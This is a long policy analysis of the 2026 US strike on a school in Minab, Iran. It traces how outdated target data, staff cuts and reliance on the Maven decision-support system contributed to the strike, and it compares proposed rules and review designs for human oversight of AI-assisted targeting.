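The optional vetting by intelligence agencies has the same weakness. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether it asked for vetting. Its officers also had a duty to check the information the DIA sent them, and intelligence staff were supposed to update old DIA data with fresh imagery. According to the New York Times, people sometimes don't verify such information in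 the opening days of a war.

Three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

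If this is true, the databases had produced a warning, it reached people with the power to stop the strikes, and they overrode it. That differs from the usual picture of a general who signs whatever arrives. The warnings may well have covered many entries, so a commander could have known that the list was out of date without knowing which building had become a school. The general who approves 400 strikes in a month is in a similar position, but the commanders before the Iran war could have reduced errors by waiting.

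It is hard to say how long they would have had to wait. The military build-up had left time for a recheck, but Bloomberg's sources said the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, leaving staff much less time than in earlier campaigns to settle the final list. An officer could reasonably have spent January on targets that seemed more urgent. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

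### From ten people to one

After becoming defense secretary, Pete Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, as Erfan summarises them, the cuts removed about 90 percent of the staff and left fewer than 20 people doing this work across the department. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

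At 15 minutes per target, ten people working ten-hour days could recheck 1,000 targets in two and a half days. One person would need 25 days. Before the cuts, a team could have finished the job in the final week before the war. The one remaining official would have needed most of the preceding month.

It is less certain that a full team would have found the school. These specialists advise on risks to civilians across an operation, and they might have examined crowded cities before a naval base in Minab. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. But he also said that people at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date while he still worked there, so the problem predated the cuts, which removed people who were trying to fix it.

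In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who said that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Officials who lost a programme they believed in have an interest in blaming its loss. Still, few dispute the direction of these changes, since Hegseth openly made "lethality" the priority. Fewer specialists were looking for errors, and lower-ranking officers could approve a strike without consulting them.

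### Whether to blame Maven

Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. This account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed in Erfan's newsletter, and does not appear in any published document. The newsletter's headline makes a stronger claim than its text, which lists outdated intelligence and the staff cuts before over-reliance on AI.

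If the account is right, the staff made an error of omission. The experiments that found people rejecting a machine's advice did not measure such errors, so they don't contradict the account.

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its position on the data seems fair, since the DIA maintained the database. But staff were reportedly relying on the system to identify deficiencies, which Palantir says was not its responsibility. Someone should have told the staff this, and it is not clear whether that duty fell to Palantir, the Pentagon's Maven office or Central Command.

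Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had failed to recognise changes in satellite pictures and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. They thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human staff. Officials also told the New York Times in March that the strike was probably the result of a common human error rather than new technology.

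Both of those accounts appeared within three weeks of the strike, six months before Bloomberg's. They explain convincingly how the wrong entry arose, but less well why nobody caught it, which reliance on Maven may help explain. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. The compound could still have been on a human-made list for years, since software that draws on an official list of military sites will tend to recommend what is on it.

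An AI program that searched the web and compared images could well have found the school, but the military already owned image-comparison software and apparently used it only on targets that a person had first found suspicious. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism.

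The New York Times compares Minab with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. No AI was involved. The software of 2026 let a headquarters act on many more old entries in a single day, but this kind of error existed before it.

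### One entry, many reviewers

| Layer | What it had to go on | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | Its own target database | Coded the building as military (The New York Times) |
| Central Command's targeting officers | The DIA's coding | Created coordinates from it (The New York Times) |
| Military lawyers | The target list | Would have removed a known school (Albergotti) |
| No-strike list | A separate list, out of date | Apparently no match (Associated Press) |
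| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before | The listed target and satellite pictures | Unclear whether anyone compared old and new (Albergotti) |
| Maven | Data from the same databases | No flag (Bloomberg, through Erfan) |
| Civilian-harm staff | Their own assessment of the site | No review (Bloomberg, through Erfan) |
| Senior commanders | The list and a warning about its age | Went ahead (CNN, through Cohen) |

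The targeting officers, the lawyers and Maven all seem to have depended on the same entry in the DIA's database. Each could have worked correctly and still passed the school along as a target. As in the error model, more reviewers who relied on that entry would not have helped.

The no-strike list was a separate record and should have been an independent check, but it seems to have had the same gap for its own reasons. Because both lists were neglected, they could agree and still be wrong, and an officer who saw a military code on one and no match on the other would have felt doubly reassured.

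Sources outside the military's systems showed that the building was a school. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website, had been online for years and appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target data with services such as Google Maps and sending mismatches to a person. This would take a few minutes for one building.

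The search looks a little easier in hindsight than it was. More than 30 schools in Iran have the same name, and they serve families close to the Revolutionary Guards, so an analyst who found the website might at first have thought it confirmed a military connection. Some of the pupils were children of officers at the base. A few more minutes with the photographs would have settled the matter, but many sites on a list of 1,000 would turn up something ambiguous, and checking each of those for a few more minutes would take a lot of time.

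### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

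Erfan treats Palantir's additions as a sign that the company's system was at fault, but companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause. The changes do suggest that the missing check was technically possible and that nobody had required it before the war. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools to prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them.

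A flagging system could save a lot of time. Suppose it flags 80 percent of wrong entries and 5 percent of sound ones. On a list of 1,000 targets with ten wrong entries, staff would receive about 58 flags. At 15 minutes each, they could review these in under 15 hours, compared with 250 hours for the whole list. They would catch eight of the ten wrong entries if they recognised the errors when reviewing the flags.

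The other two would get through, and they would look safer than before because a system built to find such errors had passed them. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to catch stale data in February were wrong about what it did. After the changes, it would catch stale data most of the time, so staff would have better reason not to check for themselves.

The new check's independence depends on which sources Maven compares. Public maps or recent pictures add information that the DIA's entry lacks, but a check against only the military's own databases may repeat their mistakes. Maven also can't correct an outdated entry in the official database. Somebody still has to do that, which is the step that failed after 2019. If nobody does, the same error can return on the next list.

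### The missing assessment and the unreleased inquiry

The American military normally assesses the results of a strike in three stages. The first two examine whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. CNN's sources said these took less than a week for Minab and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July. The sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike.

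An unnamed US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate, and the official said this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. The case, in the official's view, needed investigators who had no part in the strike. That is a reasonable concern, as the DIA would have been examining a mistake in its own database. But one of CNN's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time. The sources also suspected that leaders feared another embarrassment, since an earlier DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

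Whatever the motive, the arrangement put finding fault ahead of learning. Investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see their accounts. American forces were still bombing Iran, and the people choosing new targets could not read how their colleagues had come to choose a school. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a force that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

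The investigating general reportedly submitted the findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. The official who spoke to CNN said the case needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said he expected a full report. Hegseth promised it "when the appropriate time is right". According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released it as of 26 November 2026.

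After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the strike in less than a month. For Minab, the closest thing to an official admission is Admiral Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Trump first blamed Iran, and said in the summer that he did not think the United States had done it.

### What the legal findings cover

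A UN mission reported 157 deaths at the school and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Fact-finding missions use a lower standard of proof than a criminal court, which would have to establish what individuals knew. If everyone in the chain honestly believed that the building was military, the law on mistakes of fact would protect them from most charges.

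The warnings CNN described would therefore be central to any prosecution. An officer who knew the list was years old and approved it for convenience did not make a wholly innocent mistake, but may have known only that some entries were probably wrong. A prosecutor would still have to connect this knowledge to the school. The case would probably fail on a strict reading of intent, but it might succeed on the broader reading that Bo expects courts to adopt, under which they would consider the risks a person knowingly took. The question may never reach a judge, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

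The claim against the state is simpler, since it does not depend on anyone's intent. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol that contains Article 57, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The building was a fixed target, and a current satellite picture, a web search and a note in the military's own files were all available. A defender of the strike could reply that precautions must be feasible for the whole target list, and that no staff could have searched every site between the order and the attack. That reply is weaker if, as CNN's sources say, commanders had received warnings that the list needed to be checked again and had chosen not to wait.

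Neither CNN nor the Associated Press reported in July that the military had disciplined anyone over the strike. The Pentagon had not named the general who led the inquiry. The evidence is in a report held by the headquarters that ran the campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether the blame will fall on an analyst who failed to update an entry, the officers who reportedly set the warnings aside, or no one.

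## Proposed forms of layered review and the rules that exist

The best-known American rule on machines and lethal force probably did not apply to the software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target. The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons with autonomous functions and excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven and the software that labelled the cold store seem to fall outside it because they only make recommendations to people. A lawyer could dispute this, since the directive lists cuing targets to operators among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive.

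The exclusion matters because armed forces seem to use the newest AI models mainly for decision support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, there is no public sign that American autonomous weapons contain any of the most advanced models. But Anthropic's Claude, which is one of those models, reportedly helped organise the first 1,000 strikes on Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

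### What the directive requires

Under the directive, a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it when they use force, but the directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. That is a fair reason, but the vagueness makes it hard to show that an officer exercised too little judgment. Published Australian doctrine leaves a similar gap, and the article in The Cove offers five draft procedures that units could use until the gap is filled.

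The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without one. However, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it cannot, it will stop or request more input from the operator. Before fielding, they also check the results of realistic tests and a legal review.

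The directive's exemptions from senior review include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit this exemption, but it would still have to meet the directive's general requirement that controls make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. With such controls, the director in 2003 might have known that bringing a launcher to ready would fire a missile.

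The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of such waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The public learns little about the reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon also may not always follow its own rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that AI projects, including weapons, did not always adhere closely to the department's guidelines.

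### Approving a weapon and approving a strike

Suppose the directive did cover the software used in the cold store case. Testers show it 1,000 buildings whose use they know, and it labels 950 correctly. Senior officials could reasonably approve it for staff who check its labels. But the general who receives the folder has to decide whether the software is wrong about this particular building, and cannot tell that from its average accuracy.

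Approving a type of weapon may take months, but it does not slow individual strikes. The officials who approve the weapon are accountable for faults that testing revealed or should have revealed, such as the Patriot's misclassification of aircraft, while the general who approves a strike is accountable for attacking a particular building on a particular night. If an army treats one approval as a substitute for the other, the general can say that the Pentagon had approved the software, and the officials can say that they approved it for people who would check its output.

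Each kind of approval can still make the other more useful. Officials could refuse to field software unless its screen shows the age of every record. Officers who review strikes will find faults that the testers missed. Under the directive, a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change enough to put it outside the earlier approval. That review depends on somebody noticing the change and reporting it, and such information does not always get through. The Patriot's test results, for example, never reached the people who trained its crews.

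### Revisions in 2026 and the international talks

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum holds commanders accountable "at every level of command" for obligations concerning free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but it does not set out who should review a strike.

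A Senate bill would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the bill, a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would write the directive's senior review into law, require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. According to NOTUS, it would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would extend that standard to decision support. The bill does not define what that judgement should consist of. The Pentagon office that would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

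Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft experiment with Kahn, had the job of updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022. He told NOTUS that he worried less about the new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He said Congress could do more good by writing the human role in the use of force into law.

In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding, and it covers military AI in general, not only weapons. Under it, senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and people who use or approve military AI should be trained in ways that reduce the risk of automation bias. The cockpit experiments modestly support such training, since the lesson on automation bias reduced errors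 of commission but not errors of omission.

Draft texts in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also included measures against automation bias. States took up the subject in 2013 and set up a group of government experts in 2016. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but disagreement over definitions helped delay the talks, according to Just Security. In 2023 states told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument for a 2026 review conference, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. In November 2026 governments agreed to begin drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, the rules may again leave out software that only recommends a target.

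### Nine designs by the same measures

None of these rules sets out in detail how a superior should review a machine-assisted strike. Several proposed designs would do so, and armed forces already use parts of some of them.

| Design | Time added | Independence of the check | Who must answer | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rank rises with expected harm | Minutes to days, for the riskier cases | Low if the senior officer reads the same folder | The approving officer and whoever made the estimate | Long in use; no known comparative trial |
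| Minimum decision time | Five seconds in the main proposal | None, unless new data arrive in that time | The operator | Research on drivers and combat identification; no known weapons trial |
| Orders fixed in advance | None at the moment of attack; hours or days before | Depends on who tests the orders | The people who sign them | No known trial |
| Control graded by weapon and setting | From none to days | Varies with the grade | Whoever assigns the grade | Partly in use; no known comparative trial |
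| Judgement moved into design | None | Low for any single strike | Designers, buyers and commanders, each for their own part | No known trial |
| Reviewer with separate data who cannot see the machine's answer | About ten minutes, partly in parallel | High | The reviewer for the finding, the commander for the decision | Partial support from civilian experiments; no known military trial |
| Software that checks software | Seconds, plus time to examine its flags | High only with separate data and training | Whoever decides what to do with a flag | No known published trial |
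| Logs and sampled audits | None before the strike | High if auditors gather their own evidence | Everyone whose decision is in the log | Laboratory support for individual feedback; no known trial of the audits |
| Pause after grave harm | Hours or days, seldom | Depends on the recheck | The commander who ends the pause | No known trial |

The times are rough, and where an army has never tried a design, they are guesses about how it would work.

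### Rank, seconds and settings

American forces already refer a proposed strike to a higher-ranking officer when they expect it to kill more civilians. The best argument for this is that senior officers have little time. If a headquarters prepares 200 target folders a day and each deserves 15 minutes, one general would need 50 hours to read them all. If only one folder in ten is referred to the general, the reading takes five hours.

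The weakness is that a mistakenly low estimate, like the one for the cold store, keeps a folder away from senior officers. An army could partly fix this by also requiring a more senior reviewer when the information is uncertain. A folder would then go to a higher rank if its records were more than a year old or if it had no information on who uses the ground floor, even if the expected harm was zero. The general would know no more than the major about what was inside, but could order the drone pass. Senior review also protects civilians only until a government changes the thresholds, as Washington did in Somalia and Israel reportedly did in Gaza.

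A minimum decision time is the simplest proposal to write into law. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues for at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells would be exempt because they must react within seconds or even milliseconds. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need or require longer periods, for example where many civilians live nearby.

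The number comes mostly from studies of drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. Drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form even a basic picture of the road. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off. Viteznik also cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made soldiers worse at telling friend from enemy, and treats this as an upper limit. That seems to be a different problem, because those soldiers were working from outdated positions, while an operator who waits ten seconds in front of a live screen sees updated information.

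A five-second minimum delay would cause little disadvantage for the weapons it would cover. In that time, a fast attack boat doing 40 knots moves about 100 metres. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about a kilometre and a half, but defences against missiles would be exempt. The fear that China or Russia would gain an advantage by attacking without a delay is more serious for battles between drone swarms, where five seconds could decide many engagements.

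The larger objection is that the operator may gain very little from a five-second minimum. Viteznik begins with a naval officer who has time to read a score of 94 percent but not to ask what the other six percent contains. Five seconds would not be enough time to ask either. Viteznik concedes that a trained operator with slightly less than ten seconds failed to stop the shot at the Tornado, and says only that a minimum could make a solution possible. Extra time might have saved the Tornado because the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. A delay may therefore do more good by letting new data arrive than by letting a person think. The minimum would not affect slower chains, since the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described are already four times as long.

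Grading human control by weapon and setting avoids applying one number to every case. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea might need only an operator with a veto, while a strike on a building in a town would need a named officer's consent and a new check of who is inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross would go further and ban autonomous weapons that attack people. Directive 3000.09 already grades weapons crudely through its exemptions, and the American position that "appropriate" judgement depends on circumstances is consistent with this approach.

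The strongest argument for grading is that it directs scrutiny to decisions where there is time for it and where it could find problems. But a grade is chosen for an expected setting, and the actual setting may differ. The logic of the Patriot's automatic mode suited the edge of space but did not suit skies full of friendly aircraft. A column of tanks can drive from a desert into a village in ten minutes, and the grade would then have to change. The person best placed to notice may be an operator who has no authority to change it. An army could partly address this by letting any operator move a weapon to a stricter grade but allowing only a commander to relax it.

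### Decisions made beforehand

Commanders who would have only seconds to respond to an attack can deliberate beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A group of responsible officers, with expert advice and no time pressure, would set out what an autonomous system may do in given circumstances. Before signing, they would have to know the system well from training, simulations and exercises.

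Devitt would use simulation to let officers review a machine's decisions at a human pace. They would watch a fast defensive system in slow motion and work through its decisions one by one. For an undersea drone that drifts for weeks, the simulation would run faster than real time and show officers the few moments that mattered. For a swarm, they would see the results of many runs with different risks. This would give them an advantage over a superior who gets a radio call three minutes before a missile launch, as Admiral Less did.

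In the Tornado's case, such a directive could have limited the Patriot to targeting the types of missile Iraq was known to have, and suspended automatic fire while returning aircraft passed, but only if someone had thought of both restrictions beforehand. Devitt presents only a method, and does not set specific legal limits, assess risks or report a trial.

The medical comparison also has limits. A patient's directive is about the patient's own body, whereas officers would be deciding about other people, who have not consented. A doctor can interpret the directive when the patient's condition does not match it, but nobody has time to do this for a machine acting in milliseconds, so the machine's directive needs a default for unforeseen cases. Holding fire is the safe default for most weapons, but it may not be for a ship under missile attack. An expiry time would also help, because an order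 that was sensible while civilian flights were suspended may be dangerous once they resume.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a broader case for early decisions in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks that people under pressure are least reliable when armies count on them to override a machine. If intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, soldiers who see one look at how it moves, the time and whether it is near other threats. Santoro argues that a model could in principle use the same signs if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. A tired soldier may not do better than a model when the situation is too new for the model.

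Somebody must also decide how many missed threats to accept to avoid striking vans that carry only civilians. Santoro wants commanders and designers to set that balance in advance, so that it does not depend on each soldier's nerves. This is convincing, because Gaza and the Iran campaign both suggest that the most important choices came before any analyst opened a file.

Santoro's case against late overrides applies mainly to operators who have no more information than the system. A soldier at a checkpoint may look through the van's window and see a child's seat that the drone above cannot see, and NORAD's officers could telephone the radar stations. When an operator can get information the system lacks, a late override may be the best check available.

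Operators in this design would still watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. They could catch a software update that suddenly marks buses as troop carriers, but they would not catch the clinic, because one wrong building leaves no pattern. Slower drift is also hard to spot. If the share of wrong targets rose from 5 to 10 percent, even a monitor who learned the truth about every strike would need roughly 150 to 200 strikes to notice the change reliably. By then, 15 to 20 of those strikes would have hit the wrong target.

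Santoro would spread accountability along the whole chain and grade it by fault. An engineer who followed good practice would be held less accountable than one who ignored a known failure, much as military justice already separates honest mistakes from recklessness. For this to work, investigators need to know what the engineer knew. A proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would help by requiring companies to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before they could win a contract. An officer who received this documentation and later used the software in an unsuitable place could not plead ignorance.

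### Checks with other information

Another design uses a reviewer who has not seen the machine's label for a building. The reviewer receives only the coordinates and a question, such as who uses the building and for what. The reviewer must answer from sources outside the folder, such as a recent picture, public maps, business listings or an aid group that works in the town. Somebody then compares the reviewer's answer with the machine's.

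Suppose 10 of a day's 200 targets are wrong. The reviewers catch six of those, but they also raise doubts about 10 percent of the 190 sound targets, which is 19. The general would receive 25 disputed folders, about one in four of them wrong, compared with one in 20 of the full set. A general who gives two minutes to each of 200 folders spends 6 hours and 40 minutes. Giving 15 minutes to each of the 25 disputed folders would take about as long, 6 hours and 15 minutes, and a less senior officer could approve the rest.

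The reviewers need time as well. Checking 200 buildings at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours of work, or a day for four or five people. They can do this while planners choose weapons and aircraft, so most strikes on fixed targets don't have to wait for the review. For a launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, the check comes too late unless someone is already watching it with another sensor.

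Cymek's search task provides some experimental support for hiding the first answer, but both inspectors there had complete images, and neither had to find out who used a building. The main objection is that outside sources can be incomplete or false. An enemy could invent a clinic online to protect an arms store, and a real clinic may have no website. In the example above, four wrong targets would also pass and would appear to have been independently confirmed. No known military trial has tested the whole arrangement, although an army could run one cheaply on old cases where it now knows the truth.

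Software could do a similar comparison in seconds, and for every target. The changes to Maven after Minab partly achieve this. The strongest argument for it is coverage, since a program can check 900 buildings without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. Its value depends on how much its failures differ from those of the program it checks. Suppose each program misses one wrong target in five. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same wrong target one time in 25. If half of each program's failures have the same cause, such as an old set of images, both miss about one in nine.

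Programs trained on similar data may well fail in the same places. The paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on aerial pictures of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. A second program from another company would add little protection if it was also trained on Houston. Buyers would need to ask for separate training data and test both programs on the same known errors. Someone must also be accountable for the flags. If a program marks 60 buildings and the staff clear them all in half an hour, a log should show who cleared each one and why.

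### Audits and pauses after a strike

Logs make the other designs easier to enforce, because they record which data a person saw and what that person did. The Senate bill's records of target-selection data and logic would help, but an investigator would also need to know whether anyone opened the video. A log proves only that a step took place, so auditors have to check what was at some of the strike sites to judge whether the decisions were right.

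Auditors should choose those strikes at random, because an inquiry usually follows a complaint or a news report, and the records list the strike on the cold store as a success. If 5 percent of strikes hit the wrong target, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent do, auditors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. They could use later satellite pictures, telephone interviews and reports from people in the town. They should not work for the headquarters that approved the strikes.

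Audits would also let an army tell reviewers how their approvals turned out, the kind of feedback that made people in the monitoring experiments more careful. But audits come after the deaths, and it may take months to establish the truth about a building in enemy territory. Officers who expect punishment may also write less in the log. An army could use most audits for learning and open a disciplinary case only when an audit found signs of recklessness, though families of the dead may reasonably find that too lenient.

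A mandatory pause would require a force to stop attacking similar targets after a strike killed more than a set number of civilians or hit a protected building. Staff would recheck those targets before attacks resumed, so that what they learned from one strike could protect other people. Aviation regulators do something similar when they ground a type of aircraft after a crash. If the pause were automatic, nobody would have to risk their career by asking for it during a campaign.

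The pause could be limited to targets that might share the same error. Suppose a force bombs a school because of an old database entry, and 300 of the 1,000 buildings still on its target list have records of a similar age. Rechecking those 300 at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, or one long day for eight analysts. Meanwhile, the force could keep attacking the other 700, and its missile defences would keep operating.

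An enemy might invent deaths to trigger a pause, or a commander might deny real ones to avoid it. An office outside the command should therefore decide whether the evidence justifies a pause. It should be able to act on a strong suspicion because inquiries can be slow, and the American inquiry into Minab was still unpublished nine months later. The commander would have to sign for the decision to resume. It is hard to say how often such a rule would prevent a second mistake, because no force is known to have tried one for errors in targeting data.

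### Exceptions in wartime

Most of these rules would need an exception for emergencies. The deputy secretary can waive the Pentagon's senior review, and commanders could waive the five-second floor. A captain with a missile approaching cannot wait for a blind reviewer. But commanders find it easiest to call everything urgent in a war's opening days, when a force may attack more targets than at any later time. A loose exception could therefore suspend a check when it would cover the most strikes.

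A stricter waiver would name the officer who grants it, apply to one class of targets and expire after a day. Renewing it each morning would take little thought for a missile battery, but for a list of buildings the officer would have to write down each time what the force would lose by checking them.
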